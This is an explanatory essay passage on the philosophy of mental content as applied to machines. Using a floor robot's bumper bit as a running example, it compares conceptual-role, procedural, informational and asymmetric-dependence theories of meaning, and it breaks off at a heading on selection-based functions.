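# Can what a system does with an internal state fix what that state means? Functional and referential semantics for machines

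## What it would be for a machine's internal state to mean something

Philosophers of mind use the word "content" for what an internal state, such as a thought or a perception, is about. A theory of content tries to explain how a physical thing comes to have content, without taking meaning for granted. Most such theories began as theories of human and animal minds, but many apply to machines too, since a machine also has internal states that outside events cause and that affect what it does next. The theories disagree about what fixes a state's content. On functional accounts, content comes from the state's role in the system, meaning what causes it and what it causes. On referential accounts, content comes from a causal, informational or historical relation between the state and something in the world. On success-based accounts, a state's content is the condition under which the actions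 it causes succeed.

A simple floor robot with one bit of memory illustrates the problem. When something presses the bumper, usually a wall, the bit changes from 0 to 1, which makes the robot back up and turn. An engineer who finds a 1 in the memory might say that it means "turn", or "bumper pressed", or "obstacle ahead". A colleague might reply that it means nothing, and that the robot no more has a state about walls than a doorbell has a state about visitors.

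Real floor robots come close to this. iRobot's *Roomba Open Interface (OI) Specification*, a manual for programmers controlling a Roomba vacuum cleaner, assigns one bit to each side of the bumper, with 0 for "no bump" and 1 for "bump". A separate bit, which depends on a light sensor, is described as "wall seen". iRobot's *Reflexes*, which covers another of its robots, the Create 3, describes a bump reflex that starts when the robot runs into an "obstacle". The two manuals use different words, "bump" and "obstacle", for much the same event, and swapping them would change nothing in either robot.

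### Content, reference and error

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation. It uses "internal state" as a neutral term for a measured condition of a system that may or may not represent anything. Nobody disputes that the robot's bit is an internal state in this sense, but there is a dispute about what content it has, if any.

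If a state can be true or false, its content includes a truth condition, which is how the world has to be for the state to be true. "Obstacle ahead" is true when something blocks the way and false otherwise. Whether a state is true therefore depends on both its content and the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with the belief that today is sunny. If it had been the belief that today is hot, the same weather might have made it false.

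Reference is the relation between a word or state and the thing, kind or property it is about. There is more to a name's meaning than its reference, as the German logician Gottlob Frege showed in 1892 with two names for the planet Venus. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference. Yet a person who understands both names can still be surprised to learn that the morning star is the evening star, while nobody is surprised that the morning star is the morning star. Frege concluded that a name also has a sense, which is the way it presents the thing. Similarly, one wall can set a Roomba's bump bit by contact and its wall bit by light, and a program could respond to the first by reversing and to the second by slowing down. If these bits refer to anything, they may refer to the same wall. Nothing in so simple a machine probably deserves to be called a sense, but the example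 shows that two states can be about the same thing even when a system does different things with them.

The candidate contents differ over which cases count as misrepresentation. In each of the following situations, the bit is 1 and the robot backs up and turns.

| What has happened | "Obstacle ahead" | "Bumper pressed" | "Turn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has hit a wall | true | true | good advice |
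| Grit has jammed the bumper in; the floor ahead is clear | false | true | pointless |
| A short circuit has flipped the bit; the bumper is free and the floor clear | false | false | pointless |

The last column needs different words because "turn" is a different kind of content. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, calls contents that inform "indicative" and contents that get something done "imperative". An imperative cannot be false, but it can go wrong by being a command that the system would do better not to obey. Some states have both kinds of content, and the philosopher Ruth Millikan named these "pushmi-pullyu" representations. The bit is an obvious candidate, so it could mean both "turn" and "obstacle ahead".

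"Bumper pressed" and "obstacle ahead" also differ in how far out along the causal chain their content lies. One of the widely agreed constraints Martínez lists is that a good theory must allow for distant contents. Neuroscientists want to say that activity in a visual area of the brain represents the yellow of a taxi, and they would not be satisfied with a theory on which it could represent only activity in the preceding area.

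The bit can't simply mean whatever it correlates with, because then it could never be wrong. It correlates very well with "wall, or jammed bumper, or short circuit", and if correlation were all there was to meaning, that whole disjunction would be its content and every row of the table would be a success. Baker and colleagues make the same point with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image and then reaches left for an object on the right. The state of this person's visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so the amount of information doesn't show what has gone wrong. Correlation is also symmetric, so walls would represent bits as much as bits represent walls.

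The Roomba has a less contrived error. Its wheel counters detect that a wheel is turning but not in which direction, so the software counts up or down according to the direction of the current drive command. iRobot warns that if someone forces the wheels backwards while the robot is commanded to go forwards, the count goes up. The count is then wrong as a measure of how far the robot has advanced, though still accurate as a record of wheel movement under a forward command. The manual supports the first reading, since it gives a formula for converting counts into millimetres.

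The manual may not settle what a state means, because people wrote it. If a state has a meaning only because an outside interpreter gives it one, that meaning is derived, like the meaning of ink on paper. For example, *irobot_create_msgs* (Soragna, Kearns and Shamlian), which defines messages for iRobot's Create robots and was written for other programmers, includes a status for whether the robot is "currently kidnapped". Somebody picked that vivid name for being lifted off the floor, and the robot presumably has no notion of kidnapping.

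The best-known example of a machine whose meanings are all of this kind is the soft-drink dispenser in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). It enters a state, Q, when a customer inserts a US quarter, and sometimes when the customer inserts a worthless slug. If the dispenser is moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as the US quarter, the same objects still trigger Q. But the owners now count balboas as correct and US quarters as mistakes, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett argues, in extracts hosted by Rutgers University, that only the shared intentions of designers, owners and users make the device a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs. He then applies the same rule to humans, with natural selection in place of the designers, and denies that any deeper fact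 settles what our thoughts mean.

Many philosophers want more than that. The theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey mainly aim to explain original meaning, which a state has without borrowing it from anything else that already has meaning. "Grounding" is the usual name for whatever would connect a system's states to what they are about without an interpreter. For the floor robot, the test is whether the bit would still mean anything if we burned the manual and forgot what the designers had in mind.

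### Two questions

That test contains two questions: what makes a state meaningful at all, and what gives it one particular content rather than another. Martínez calls these the representational status question and the content question, and illustrates both with the hippocampus. Cognitive scientists treat the activity of certain hippocampal cells as a representation, but not the cells' colour, and it would be good to have a principled reason for the difference. There should also be a reason for saying that the activity represents places rather than days of the week.

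"Nothing" answers the status question of whether the bit means anything. "Turn", "bumper pressed" and "obstacle ahead" are competing answers to the content question of what it means. It is easy to mistake an argument about one question for an argument about the other. Even if no fact about the robot favours "obstacle ahead" over "bumper pressed", the bit may still have a meaning that is vaguer than any English phrase we would use for it. Nor would a proof that the bit is a genuine representation show which of the three phrases is correct. Some theorists, including the philosopher Nicholas Shea, nevertheless hold that the two questions need answering together.

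There is some reason to count the bit as a representation. Something in the robot responds to it, whereas nothing in a tree reads the rings that carry information about the tree's age, as Martínez observes. Baker and colleagues distinguish four things that people look for in a representation: that the state carries information, that the information is relevant to the system's goals, that it is in a format the system could use, and that the system does use it. The bit plausibly has all four. Whether that is enough depends on how liberal a standard one adopts, and researchers disagree even about the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signals by which bacteria sense their own numbers. On stricter views, a state has content only if the content helps to explain what the system does, and a wiring diagram already explains every move the floor robot makes.

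The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The content of the state is *cat*, its target (the thing it is aimed at on that occasion) is the paper, and the error is the mismatch between them. If the robot's bit means "obstacle ahead", then its target when the bumper jams is a stretch of empty floor. A full theory therefore also has to explain why the bit was aimed at the floor in front of the robot and not at, say, the bumper.

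### Symbols and vectors

The floor robot example makes it artificially easy to tell which state the questions are about. It is still fairly obvious in an older, symbolic program, which might store the expression OBSTACLE(NORTH) in a list and use rules that check whether exactly that expression is present. The program would run the same if OBSTACLE were replaced with X17 throughout. In a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, each layer computes a vector for each piece of text. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, often thousands of them, and no single number need stand for anything. Information about an obstacle mentioned in the text may be spread across many numbers that also carry a good deal of other information, and their values vary by degrees, whereas a symbol is simply present or absent. Martínez treats contrasts like this one as differences in the format of representations.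 Because of this format, someone has to find a language model's state before anyone can ask what it means. Researchers often do so with a probe, a small model that they train to read a chosen piece of information from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that something could use, but, as Baker and colleagues stress, it does not show that the network uses it. To learn that, researchers have to intervene by changing the state and watching what the network then does.

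### What counts as response

Could a system's response to a state, and that alone, fix what the state means? The answer depends on how much "response" takes in.

What a system does with a state might include only its outward behaviour, which is roughly how the behaviourists of the mid-twentieth century thought about minds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), "Amelia is thirsty" would mean that Amelia is disposed to drink if someone offers her water. The standard objection is that no mental state produces behaviour by itself. Gene may believe that it is going to rain and still leave his umbrella at home, because he enjoys singing in the rain. The robot raises a more basic problem, which is that its outward behaviour does not show whether it has a memory bit at all, since a clockwork robot without one could make exactly the same movements in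 the same rooms.

Or "response" might mean the whole internal role of the state between inputs and outputs. An early way of making this exact was the machine table, a list of instructions with the form: if the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>. The floor robot's table is short:

- Bit 0, bumper free: drive forward, and leave the bit at 0.
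- Bit 0, bumper pressed: stop, and set the bit to 1.
- Bit 1, bumper pressed: back up and turn, and leave the bit at 1.
- Bit 1, bumper free: back up and turn, and set the bit to 0.

This role includes what would happen as well as what does. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) likewise includes in a thought's role the effects it would have had in other circumstances. A robot that only ever operates in an empty hangar and never touches anything still has all four lines, none of which contains the word "wall".

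The state's role involves walls only if that role includes things outside the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "short-arm" theories, on which inputs and outputs stop at the sensors and motors, from "long-arm" theories, on which they are events involving objects in the environment. On a long-arm description, the robot's input is a wall striking the bumper and its output is the robot moving away from the wall. The description can also include the result of the action. iRobot's description of the bump reflex does this in a small way, since the reflex continues until the robot "has cleared the bump". If a technician presses the bumper while the robot is on a workbench with its wheels in the air, the machine table is the same and the motors turn as usual, but there is no wall and the robot doesn't move away from anything.

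Two people may agree about every fact concerning the robot and still disagree about whether its response can fix what the bit refers to, because they differ only over where the response ends. One says it cannot, because the machine table contains nothing about walls, while the other says it can, because the bit gets the robot clear of walls. The wider reading makes "yes" easier to defend, but it does so by counting part of the robot's relation to the world as part of its response, and that relation was already necessary according to referential accounts.

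## Accounts that define meaning by a state's role in the system

Philosophers developed the idea that a state's meaning is its role under the name conceptual role semantics, and researchers in artificial intelligence developed it separately as procedural semantics. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, found it odd that the two groups never referred to each other. The procedural version is easier to start with because its proponents were trying to build something.

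### Meaning as a procedure

William Woods, a computer scientist who worked on programs that answered questions in English, complained in *What's in a Link* (1975) that linguists and philosophers had each explained only part of meaning. Linguists translated sentences into a formal notation. Philosophers stated when complex sentences in such a notation are true, given the truth conditions of the simple ones, but most had no account of what makes a simple sentence like "snow is white" true. Woods proposed that anyone who knows what that sentence means must have stored some effective way of deciding whether it is true in a given state of the world. A procedure that takes a situation and returns "true" or "false" would therefore specify the sentence's truth conditions.

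Woods thought such procedures could at best define a partial function, which returns "true" in some cases, "false" in others and nothing in the rest. Some procedures need historical facts that are no longer available, so a system has to infer what they would have returned. The approach is attractive because a real machine can carry out a procedure, so an explanation that begins with English words ends up, in his words, "anchored to physics".

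The floor robot has one procedure of this kind. It drives forward and sets the bit to 1 if the bumper goes in. When grit has jammed the bumper, the procedure returns 1 even though the floor ahead is clear. If the procedure is the meaning, that 1 is correct, and the bit means something like "bumper pressed". For the 1 to be a mistake, the procedure must be a fallible test for something else, and we need to know what makes that thing its target. The philosopher Patrick Suppes faced a similar gap in *Procedural semantics*. He held that properties are abstractions of procedures, so two methods of finding out whether a flower is a hybrid can test for the same property. Similarly, a Roomba's bump test and light test might both test for walls. But Suppes conceded that nobody had a precise theory of how to get from the procedures to the property. Block reports that the philosopher Jerry Fodor complained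 that a procedure that searches a data bank only ever delivers more words.

### Sloman's definitions

In 1985, ten years after Woods, Aaron Sloman, a philosopher working on artificial intelligence, argued in *What enables a machine to understand?* against the view that every meaning in a computer is derived. His definitions are short enough to test one at a time. He listed about a dozen typical conditions for using a symbol with understanding, rather than necessary and sufficient ones, and thought it pointless to ask which of them *real* understanding requires.

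Sloman's definition for actions is that a symbol denotes an action to a machine if it makes the machine perform that action. By this definition, the robot's bit denotes backing up and turning. He thought this kind of imperative meaning was basic in computers, where even an expression that stands for a value is often an instruction to compute that value.

On his account, a symbol refers to an object if it makes the machine's activities relate to or involve that object. He had in mind a memory address, which directs the machine to exactly one location. The condition works well there, but "involve" is too loose for objects outside the machine. When the bit is 1, the robot's activities involve the wall it is backing away from, but they also involve the floor and the battery.

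Numbers have their own clause because no cause can connect a machine to the number five. A symbol refers to a number if it belongs to a class of symbols that the machine manipulates in the way characteristic of counting and adding. In *The Computational Origin of Representation* (2020), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi illustrates why the manipulation matters by imagining someone who finds the pattern 11010 inside an alien's computer. In the arithmetic that nearly all our own computers use, the pattern is −6. On a machine that negates a number by swapping its 0s and 1s, it is −5. If the first bit is a minus sign, it is −10, and if the machine has no negative numbers, it is 26. The finder would have to watch the machine add and negate to tell which number the pattern represents.

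The last of these definitions concerns facts. An expression means that P if, in certain contexts, it causes the machine to do certain things only if P is the case. P can be a fact about anything, so the definition now covers the world outside the machine. The robot's program in effect contains the instruction "if the bit is 1, back up and turn". The test in that instruction lets the robot back up only if the memory cell holds a 1, so by Sloman's definition the test means that the cell holds a 1. For the test to mean "obstacle ahead", the robot would have to back up only when there is an obstacle, but grit in the bumper can make it back up when there is none. Limiting the contexts to those in which the bumper works would assume the content we were trying to derive, because "works" here means something like "goes in only when there is an obstacle". Taken strictly, the definition tends to make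 the test mean whatever is nearest in the causal chain, because the nearest link fails least often.

Sloman treated reference to the outside world as a separate and harder problem. He compared two machines. P1 has cameras, mechanical arms and a text terminal. P2 has only the terminal, and its program is the same except that it lacks the parts that work the cameras and arms. He held that P2 could still think about the same world as P1, as a blind and paralysed person can, or as palaeontologists can think about prehistory. But the terminal still links P2 causally to the world, since someone at the other end may have seen things. Without that link, all of the machine's thoughts would have the form "there is a tower with such and such features". They would describe an abstract possible world, not the Tower of London or magnetism as it exists in our world.

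A symbol's role limits what it could be about, much as axioms limit what their terms could mean. The axioms of Euclid's geometry rule out many interpretations of "point" and "line" without singling one out. Structures that guide a machine's actions also narrow the possible interpretations, because the machine's actions and perceptions would fit together coherently only in some environments. For the floor robot, these environments contain things that stop it and that it can get away from by turning, such as walls, sofas or sleeping dogs. Causal links reduce the number of candidates, though Sloman doubted that they ever remove all ambiguity.

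### Roles and where they stop

In the philosophers' version, a state's role is mainly its role in reasoning. In a simplified example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, having the concept *vixen* means being prepared to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and then to infer "x is a mammal".

Many words, unlike *vixen*, have no definition, and these words support the theory better. Block recalls his first physics course, which introduced "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" together. He learned how the new terms relate to one another, as force does to mass and acceleration in *F* = *ma*, along with some links to old terms and, most importantly, how to get the right numbers. He never learned definitions of the new terms in words he already knew. This also gives Block an answer to an argument of Fodor's. If we learn a word by defining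 it in terms we already have, and most words have no such definition, then each new word must match a concept we were born with, even the concept of a zipper. On the role account, the learner needs no matching concept, since the word only has to start functioning in the right way.

A conceptual role leaves out most of a symbol's causes and effects. Block compares it with the culinary role of herring, which includes whatever bears on human dining and excludes any amusement that herring give to penguins. Conceptual role likewise keeps what bears on inference, decision and the like. Block's example is a system that contains the sentence FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if … then" if the sentence has effects such as these:

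- Given FELIX IS A CAT, the system tends to write down FELIX IS AN ANIMAL.
- Given FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to write down FELIX IS NOT A CAT.
- Given the question whether Felix is an animal, it tends to search for FELIX IS A CAT.

The system has these tendencies even if nobody ever mentions Felix again.

Block's "short-arm" roles include nothing outside the body, while the philosopher Gilbert Harman's "long-arm" roles also include relations to things in the world, even things in the past and future. In a passage reprinted in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Harman insists that this is the only proper way to conceive of a role. For Harman, part of what makes something the concept *red* is its involvement in the perception of red objects.

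Block objects that Harman's roles have to be very long. Suppose you overhear a conversation about Aristotle and misunderstand nearly all of it. You can still refer to Aristotle afterwards, although most of what you believe about him is false. To account for this, your role for "Aristotle" would have to run through the people you overheard, then through their sources, and so on back to Aristotle himself. A causal theory of reference describes just this kind of chain. The part of Harman's role inside the body is then Block's role, and the part outside is something very like a theory of reference. Block thinks the dispute is verbal unless Harman can show a difference between the two views.

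His own theory therefore has two factors. The internal factor is the state's role, counting only what happens within the skin. The external factor is reference or truth conditions, which he leaves to a causal theory or some other account. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same external factor but differ in role, much as Frege's two names for Venus share a reference but not a sense. When two people say "I am ill", the role is the same but the external factor differs.

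Fodor and fellow philosopher Ernest Lepore asked what holds the two factors together, and why a sentence couldn't have the role of "water is greenish" yet be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies, reasonably, that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they call them factors of meaning, but that leaves the question unanswered.

Block had offered a better account in 1986, arguing that a state's role determines what kind of relation reference is. Suppose Moses was really a fig merchant who made up the story of the burning bush. Most of us would conclude that Moses didn't do what the Bible says, rather than that Moses never existed. Block argues that because we use names this way, a name refers to the person at the other end of the causal chain, whatever that person did. If we had been disposed to say "then there was no Moses",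 names would have referred to whoever fits the description. The role therefore determines which relation counts as reference, but who a name refers to also depends on facts about the world. This is a good answer for people, but it depends on dispositions to judge cases like the fig merchant's, which a floor robot doesn't have.

### How a role could fix the meaning of "and"

The role account does best with logical words. Suppose a system uses an unfamiliar sign, #, between sentences. Whenever it accepts both *p* and *q*, it is prepared to accept "*p* # *q*". Whenever it accepts "*p* # *q*", it is prepared to accept *p* and to accept *q*. If these moves never lead from truth to falsehood, they fix the truth table for #. The rule for adding the sign makes "*p* # *q*" true when both parts are true, and the rules for removing it make "*p* # *q*" false when either part is false. That covers all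 four combinations, so # means "and". The argument needs the assumption about truth because, as Sloman noticed, swapping "true" and "false" throughout turns the table for "and" into the one for "or".

It remains to say how a physical system could come to have such a role. Piantadosi complains that role theorists had never said what a role is in computational terms, and he fills the gap with combinatory logic, a formalism from the early twentieth century. It needs only two operations:

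- K *x* *y* → *x*
- S *x* *y* *z* → *x* *z* (*y* *z*)

K takes two things and throws the second away. S takes three things, applies each of the first two to the third, and then applies one result to the other. Neither has anything to do with logic in particular. But with a technique called Church encoding, one can build structures out of S and K that act on one another as truth values, numbers or other objects do. Piantadosi gives this encoding, among other possible ones:

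- true = K K
- false = K
- and = S (S (S S)) (K (K K))

If we apply "and" to *x* and *y* and follow the two rules, we reach *x* (K K) *y* (K *y*), where terms group from the left. What happens next depends on *x*:

- If *x* is true, we have K K (K K) *y* (K *y*). This reduces to K *y* (K *y*), and then to *y*.
- If *x* is false, we have K (K K) *y* (K *y*). This reduces to K K (K *y*), and then to K, which is false.

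So "and true *y*" gives *y*, and "and false *y*" gives false. Both rules follow. If *x* and *y* are both true, the result is true. If the result is true, *x* must be true, because a false *x* would give false. The result is then the same as *y*, so *y* is true too. The string S (S (S S)) (K (K K)) doesn't look like conjunction and would mean nothing by itself, but it is called "and" because of what it does to K K and K.

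To learn an encoding, Piantadosi's program starts with a few facts, such as that the successor of winter is spring, and searches for structures that make them all true. It ranks the solutions by running time, with the fastest first. The structures it finds can also predict facts it was not given. In one test, the program received facts about which of four objects attract and repel one another, without labels for positive and negative. After one further fact, that a new object and a negative one attract each other, it gave the new object the same structure as the positives and so predicted the new object's interactions with the others.

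Piantadosi argues that neural networks could implement S and K directly, since both are simple operations on branching trees. But he found the encodings with an exhaustive search program, which probably needs exponentially more computation as the number of symbols grows, and he doesn't offer it as a model of how people learn. The work therefore shows that a network could implement the role of "and" and that a learner could find such roles from examples, but not that ordinary training would produce them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) do argue, in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, that language models probably get meaning from conceptual role.

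This success is more limited for the seasons. The program learns four symbols and a successor operation that takes each one to the next and the last back to the first. The same structures would represent north, east, south and west equally well. Piantadosi observes that, perceptual links aside, the fact that spring follows winter has the same structure as a fact about somebody's father. This isn't a problem for "and", which doesn't refer to anything in the world, but a symbol for winter should have some connection to winter.

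### The giant lookup table

Sloman imagines a programmer who foresees every question we will ask a machine and stores an answer to each. The machine responds correctly, but only because its answers were stored in advance. Few people would say that it means anything by them, so it would be a counterexample to the view that meaning is a matter of giving the right responses.

The lookup table is a counterexample to behaviourism, but role theorists reply that its stored answers don't interact. The table may have "yes" beside "Is Felix a cat?" and "yes" beside "Is Felix an animal?", but nothing leads from one to the other, and changing the first entry would leave the second as it was. So nothing in the table has the role of "cat". A table of verdicts on every ordered pair drawn from 1,000 sentences would need a million entries to imitate "and", and would have none for the 1,001st sentence. Piantadosi's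 structure is seven letters long and handles any pair. Sloman adds that indefinitely many "what if" statements are true of us and false of the table. This matters in practice because no finite set of tests can rule out such a machine, which may later behave badly in ways we didn't expect.

Piantadosi also objects to a program that stores the facts about the seasons in a database, because it couldn't generalize and because looking up an answer has no semantic content. The point about generalizing is sound, but the point about content is harder for him to use, since rewriting strings of S and K doesn't involve actual seasons either. If his system has meanings that the database lacks, the difference has to come from how its states interact.

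Lookup is also fine when the table is complete. The truth table for "and" is a lookup table with four rows. The floor robot's machine table has four lines, which cover every combination of bit and bumper, so no unanticipated input can reveal a gap in it. The robot neither has nor appears to have a richer organization, so a role theorist must get the bit's meaning from those four lines alone.

### Holism

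Suppose you are prepared to infer DANGEROUS from TIGER and your neighbour isn't. Block asks whether TIGER has the same role for both of you. If every inferential link counts, it doesn't, and so the symbols linked to TIGER also differ in role, as do the symbols linked to those. No two people would then share a concept, and nobody would keep one for long, since learning anything new changes the links. Fodor and Lepore argued that conceptual role semantics leads to this holism, and that holism makes a workable psychology of meaning impossible. Psychologists want to generalize about people who believe the same thing, but under holism no two people would share a belief.

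The same problem arises for the robot if an update makes it beep whenever the bit changes to 1. The bit's links to bumping and turning are unchanged, but if every link counts toward its meaning, the bit now means something different.

One way out is to let only some links count toward meaning. The obvious candidates are analytic inferences, which hold by virtue of meaning alone, such as the inference from "bachelor" to "male". The philosopher W. V. Quine had cast serious doubt on whether any clear line separates these from the rest. Block adds that they wouldn't be enough anyway, because if we limit the role of "cat" to what is true by definition, we lose the inference to "can probably purr", and what remains is the same as the role of "dog". Block also mentions Christopher Peacocke's proposal to count the inferences that people find compelling without further reason, and Paul Horwich's proposal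 to count the regularities that explain all the other uses of a word. Both work well for "and", whose rules explain everything else we do with it. Horwich's also excludes the beep, since the robot's turning explains how the bit keeps it moving and the beep explains nothing further. It is much less clear which regularities would be basic for "tiger".

The other response is to require only that meanings be similar. Block would replace "same" and "different" with degrees of similarity, much as decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. Your TIGER and your neighbour's would then be similar enough for most purposes. But the similarity is hard to measure. To compare the two TIGERs, we look at whether both are linked to DANGEROUS, and to do that we must already have matched your DANGEROUS with your neighbour's. If we have only the links between symbols, we must match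 everything at once, and more than one matching may fit, as with the seasons and the compass points. The external factor would help, because we could start by matching symbols that refer to the same things, but the comparison would then no longer depend on internal role alone.

In *What Did You Mean by That?*, Rapaport accepts holism but replies that people can still understand each other because they can negotiate meanings. This is a plausible account of how speakers in conversation cope with differences in meaning, but it doesn't explain when two states have the same meaning.

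### What the robot's bit means on these accounts

Role theorists disagree about whether the bit means anything. Sloman finds no sharp boundary between systems that understand symbols and systems that don't, and he would presumably say the bit has a primitive meaning. Block's theory applies to thoughts with recombinable parts and a role in reasoning, neither of which the bit has, and he says he would settle for a theory of human meaning alone. Sloman points out that in some planning programs, one expression can serve as an assertion when stored, a question when looked up and an instruction when set as a goal. If the robot could use OBSTACLE(NORTH) in all these ways, we would have good reason to separate what the expression is about from what the robot does about it, but the bit's only use is to make the robot turn.

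The functional account therefore best supports the content "back up and turn". A role that stops at the robot's boundary may add something like "bumper pressed", or "signal on the bumper wire" if we draw the boundary on the inner side of the sensor, but it doesn't add "obstacle ahead". The robot goes through the same lines of its machine table when grit jams the bumper as when it hits a wall, so nothing in the role makes the 1 caused by grit a mistake.

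If the bit's role extends into the room, it includes responses to walls but also to grit, since grit sets the bit too. Counting the response to grit as an error requires a standard for what the bit ought to respond to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides role theorists into naturalists and "normativists", and normativists could say that the relevant role is the one the system ought to have. For a floor robot, the obvious source of that "ought" is iRobot's intentions, which would make the bit's meaning derived. Naturalists have to find the standard in the facts about what the robot does and would do, and its four-line table doesn't contain one.

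## Accounts that define meaning by a relation to the world

If nothing inside a machine fixes what its states refer to, the obvious alternative is that their causes do. In 1977 the philosopher Dennis Stampe asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both, so likeness can't settle the question. It is a picture of Judy because she was involved, in the right way, in producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the later history of such theories as largely a series of attempts to explain what "the right way" is.

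### Information and the disjunction problem

*Naturalizing Content*, by the philosopher Paul Boghossian, gives the basic formula: a mental symbol expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the symbol. In 1981 Fred Dretske developed a version that relies more on information than on causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that a state of type R indicates a condition C if and only if P(C | R) = 1, given certain background conditions. C need not cause R, since both may have a common cause. The link must be more than a coincidence, but it need not be a law of nature. For example, if there is someone at the door whenever a doorbell rings in Dretske's neighbourhood, the ringing indicates a visitor. It would no longer do so if squirrels began to ring the doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts.

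Strict indication accounts for error no better than correlation does. If only walls press our floor robot's bumper, a 1 indicates a wall. But once a child starts kicking the bumper, a 1 indicates only "wall or kick", so a 1 that follows a kick is correct. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

Dretske's early solution was to separate learning from later use. While someone is learning to recognise dogs, a teacher makes sure that only dogs trigger the new mental symbol. After that, if a fox triggers the symbol, that is an error. Fodor replied that a fox would have triggered the symbol just as well on the last day of training, so the learner might equally have learned "dog or fox". Appealing to what the teacher had in mind would make the symbol's meaning depend on the teacher's. The same objection applies to a robot that engineers train in a laboratory where nobody kicks it, since a kick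 there would also have set the bit.

### A definition that experiments can test

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the answer depends on the surroundings and writes them into the definition. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018), an internal variable X is a symbol for an external variable x, relative to a set of environments E, if and only if someone who knows X can predict x well in those environments. Armstrong suggests measuring this by low conditional entropy, H(x | X), or high mutual information, I(X, x). The standard formulas are:

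- H(x | X) = −Σ p(x, X) log₂ p(x | X)
- I(X, x) = H(x) − H(x | X)

H(x) is our uncertainty about x before we look at X, and H(x | X) is our uncertainty afterwards. For example, suppose that something blocks the robot's way in a tenth of the moments we check, so H(x) is about 0.47 bits. If only obstacles press the bumper, the robot's memory bit removes all of this uncertainty, and the mutual information is also 0.47 bits. Now suppose that kicks and grit also press it, making the memory bit 1 in another tenth of the moments, when the way is clear. When the bit is 0, we still know that nothing is there, but when it is 1, which is now a fifth of the time, the odds of an obstacle are even. The remaining uncertainty is 0.2 bits, and the mutual information falls to 0.27 bits. The memory bit is now a worse symbol for obstacles, though it is still a perfect symbol for the state of the bumper.

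Armstrong gives the example of a thermostat whose internal variable follows the temperature of the room almost perfectly in a laboratory. In ordinary life, the variable may stop matching the room's temperature because the sun shines on the thermometer or somebody replaces its wire. The variable still follows the current in the wire, so Armstrong concludes that the thermostat is better described as measuring current. A person who wants to know the temperature can track it in more environments, for example by moving the thermometer into the shade, though a clever enough adversary could still fool them.

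On this approach, some questions about content have no answer until we widen E. If engineers train a network to separate pictures of black cats from pictures of white dogs, its output is equally a symbol for "cat" and for "black". Armstrong argues that the two words are synonyms within the training set, so we need a white cat or a black dog to distinguish them.

This definition is an improvement because two people who disagree about whether a state represents something can each name a set of environments and take measurements. But it inherits two problems. One follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. If obstacles affect the robot's bit only through the bumper, the bit can't share more information with obstacles than it does with the bumper, so "bumper pressed" always scores at least as high on this measure as "obstacle ahead". Giving the robot several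 senses doesn't avoid this, because the theorem also applies to all of them taken together.

The other problem is that mutual information does not depend on which value goes with which condition. If we invert the signal from the bumper, the robot will push against walls and back away from open floor, but its bit will predict obstacles as well as before. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case, a person wearing prism glasses. In both cases, only what the system does with the information shows that something is wrong.

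### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to special surroundings or to a learning period. His idea was that some causes of a symbol depend on others. On a dark night a fox can make me think *dog*, but only because dogs make me think *dog* and the fox looks like one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory comes down to three conditions, which together are enough for a symbol "X" to mean X:

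1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else causes "X"s, it does so only because Xs do, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence holds at any given time, and is not a matter of which link came first.

To apply the test, we imagine breaking each link in turn. If dogs no longer made me think *dog*, foxes wouldn't either. If I learned to tell foxes from dogs, dogs would still make me think *dog*. So the symbol means *dog*, and a fox that triggers it causes an error. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes them salivate only because food did so first, but nobody thinks that salivating means *food*.

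For the robot, the same test disappointingly favours "bumper pressed" over "wall" as the meaning of the bit. If we cover the walls in foam so soft that the bumper doesn't go in, walls no longer set the bit but kicks still do, so the effect of kicks doesn't depend on the effect of walls. The effect of walls does depend on the effect of bumper presses, because walls would stop setting the bit if presses did. The reverse isn't true, since presses still set the bit when the walls are covered in foam. "Signal on the bumper wire" does better still, because if we cut the wire near the bumper, presses no longer set the bit but a signal fed in past the cut still does. Fodor discussed the parallel problem for dogs, which affect the mind only through how they look and sound.

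The main difficulty is explaining why the dependence would hold at all. A symbol in the brain is some set of chemical events, and a drug or an electrode could presumably produce those events whether or not dogs could. It is also unclear why foxes would be able to produce them only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the symbol means *dog* and we mistake foxes for dogs, but that assumes the meaning the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor limits the theory to "intact" perceivers and thinkers, which might exclude the drug and the electrode, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he then needs an account of what it is for a perceiver to work properly.

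### Functions from selection

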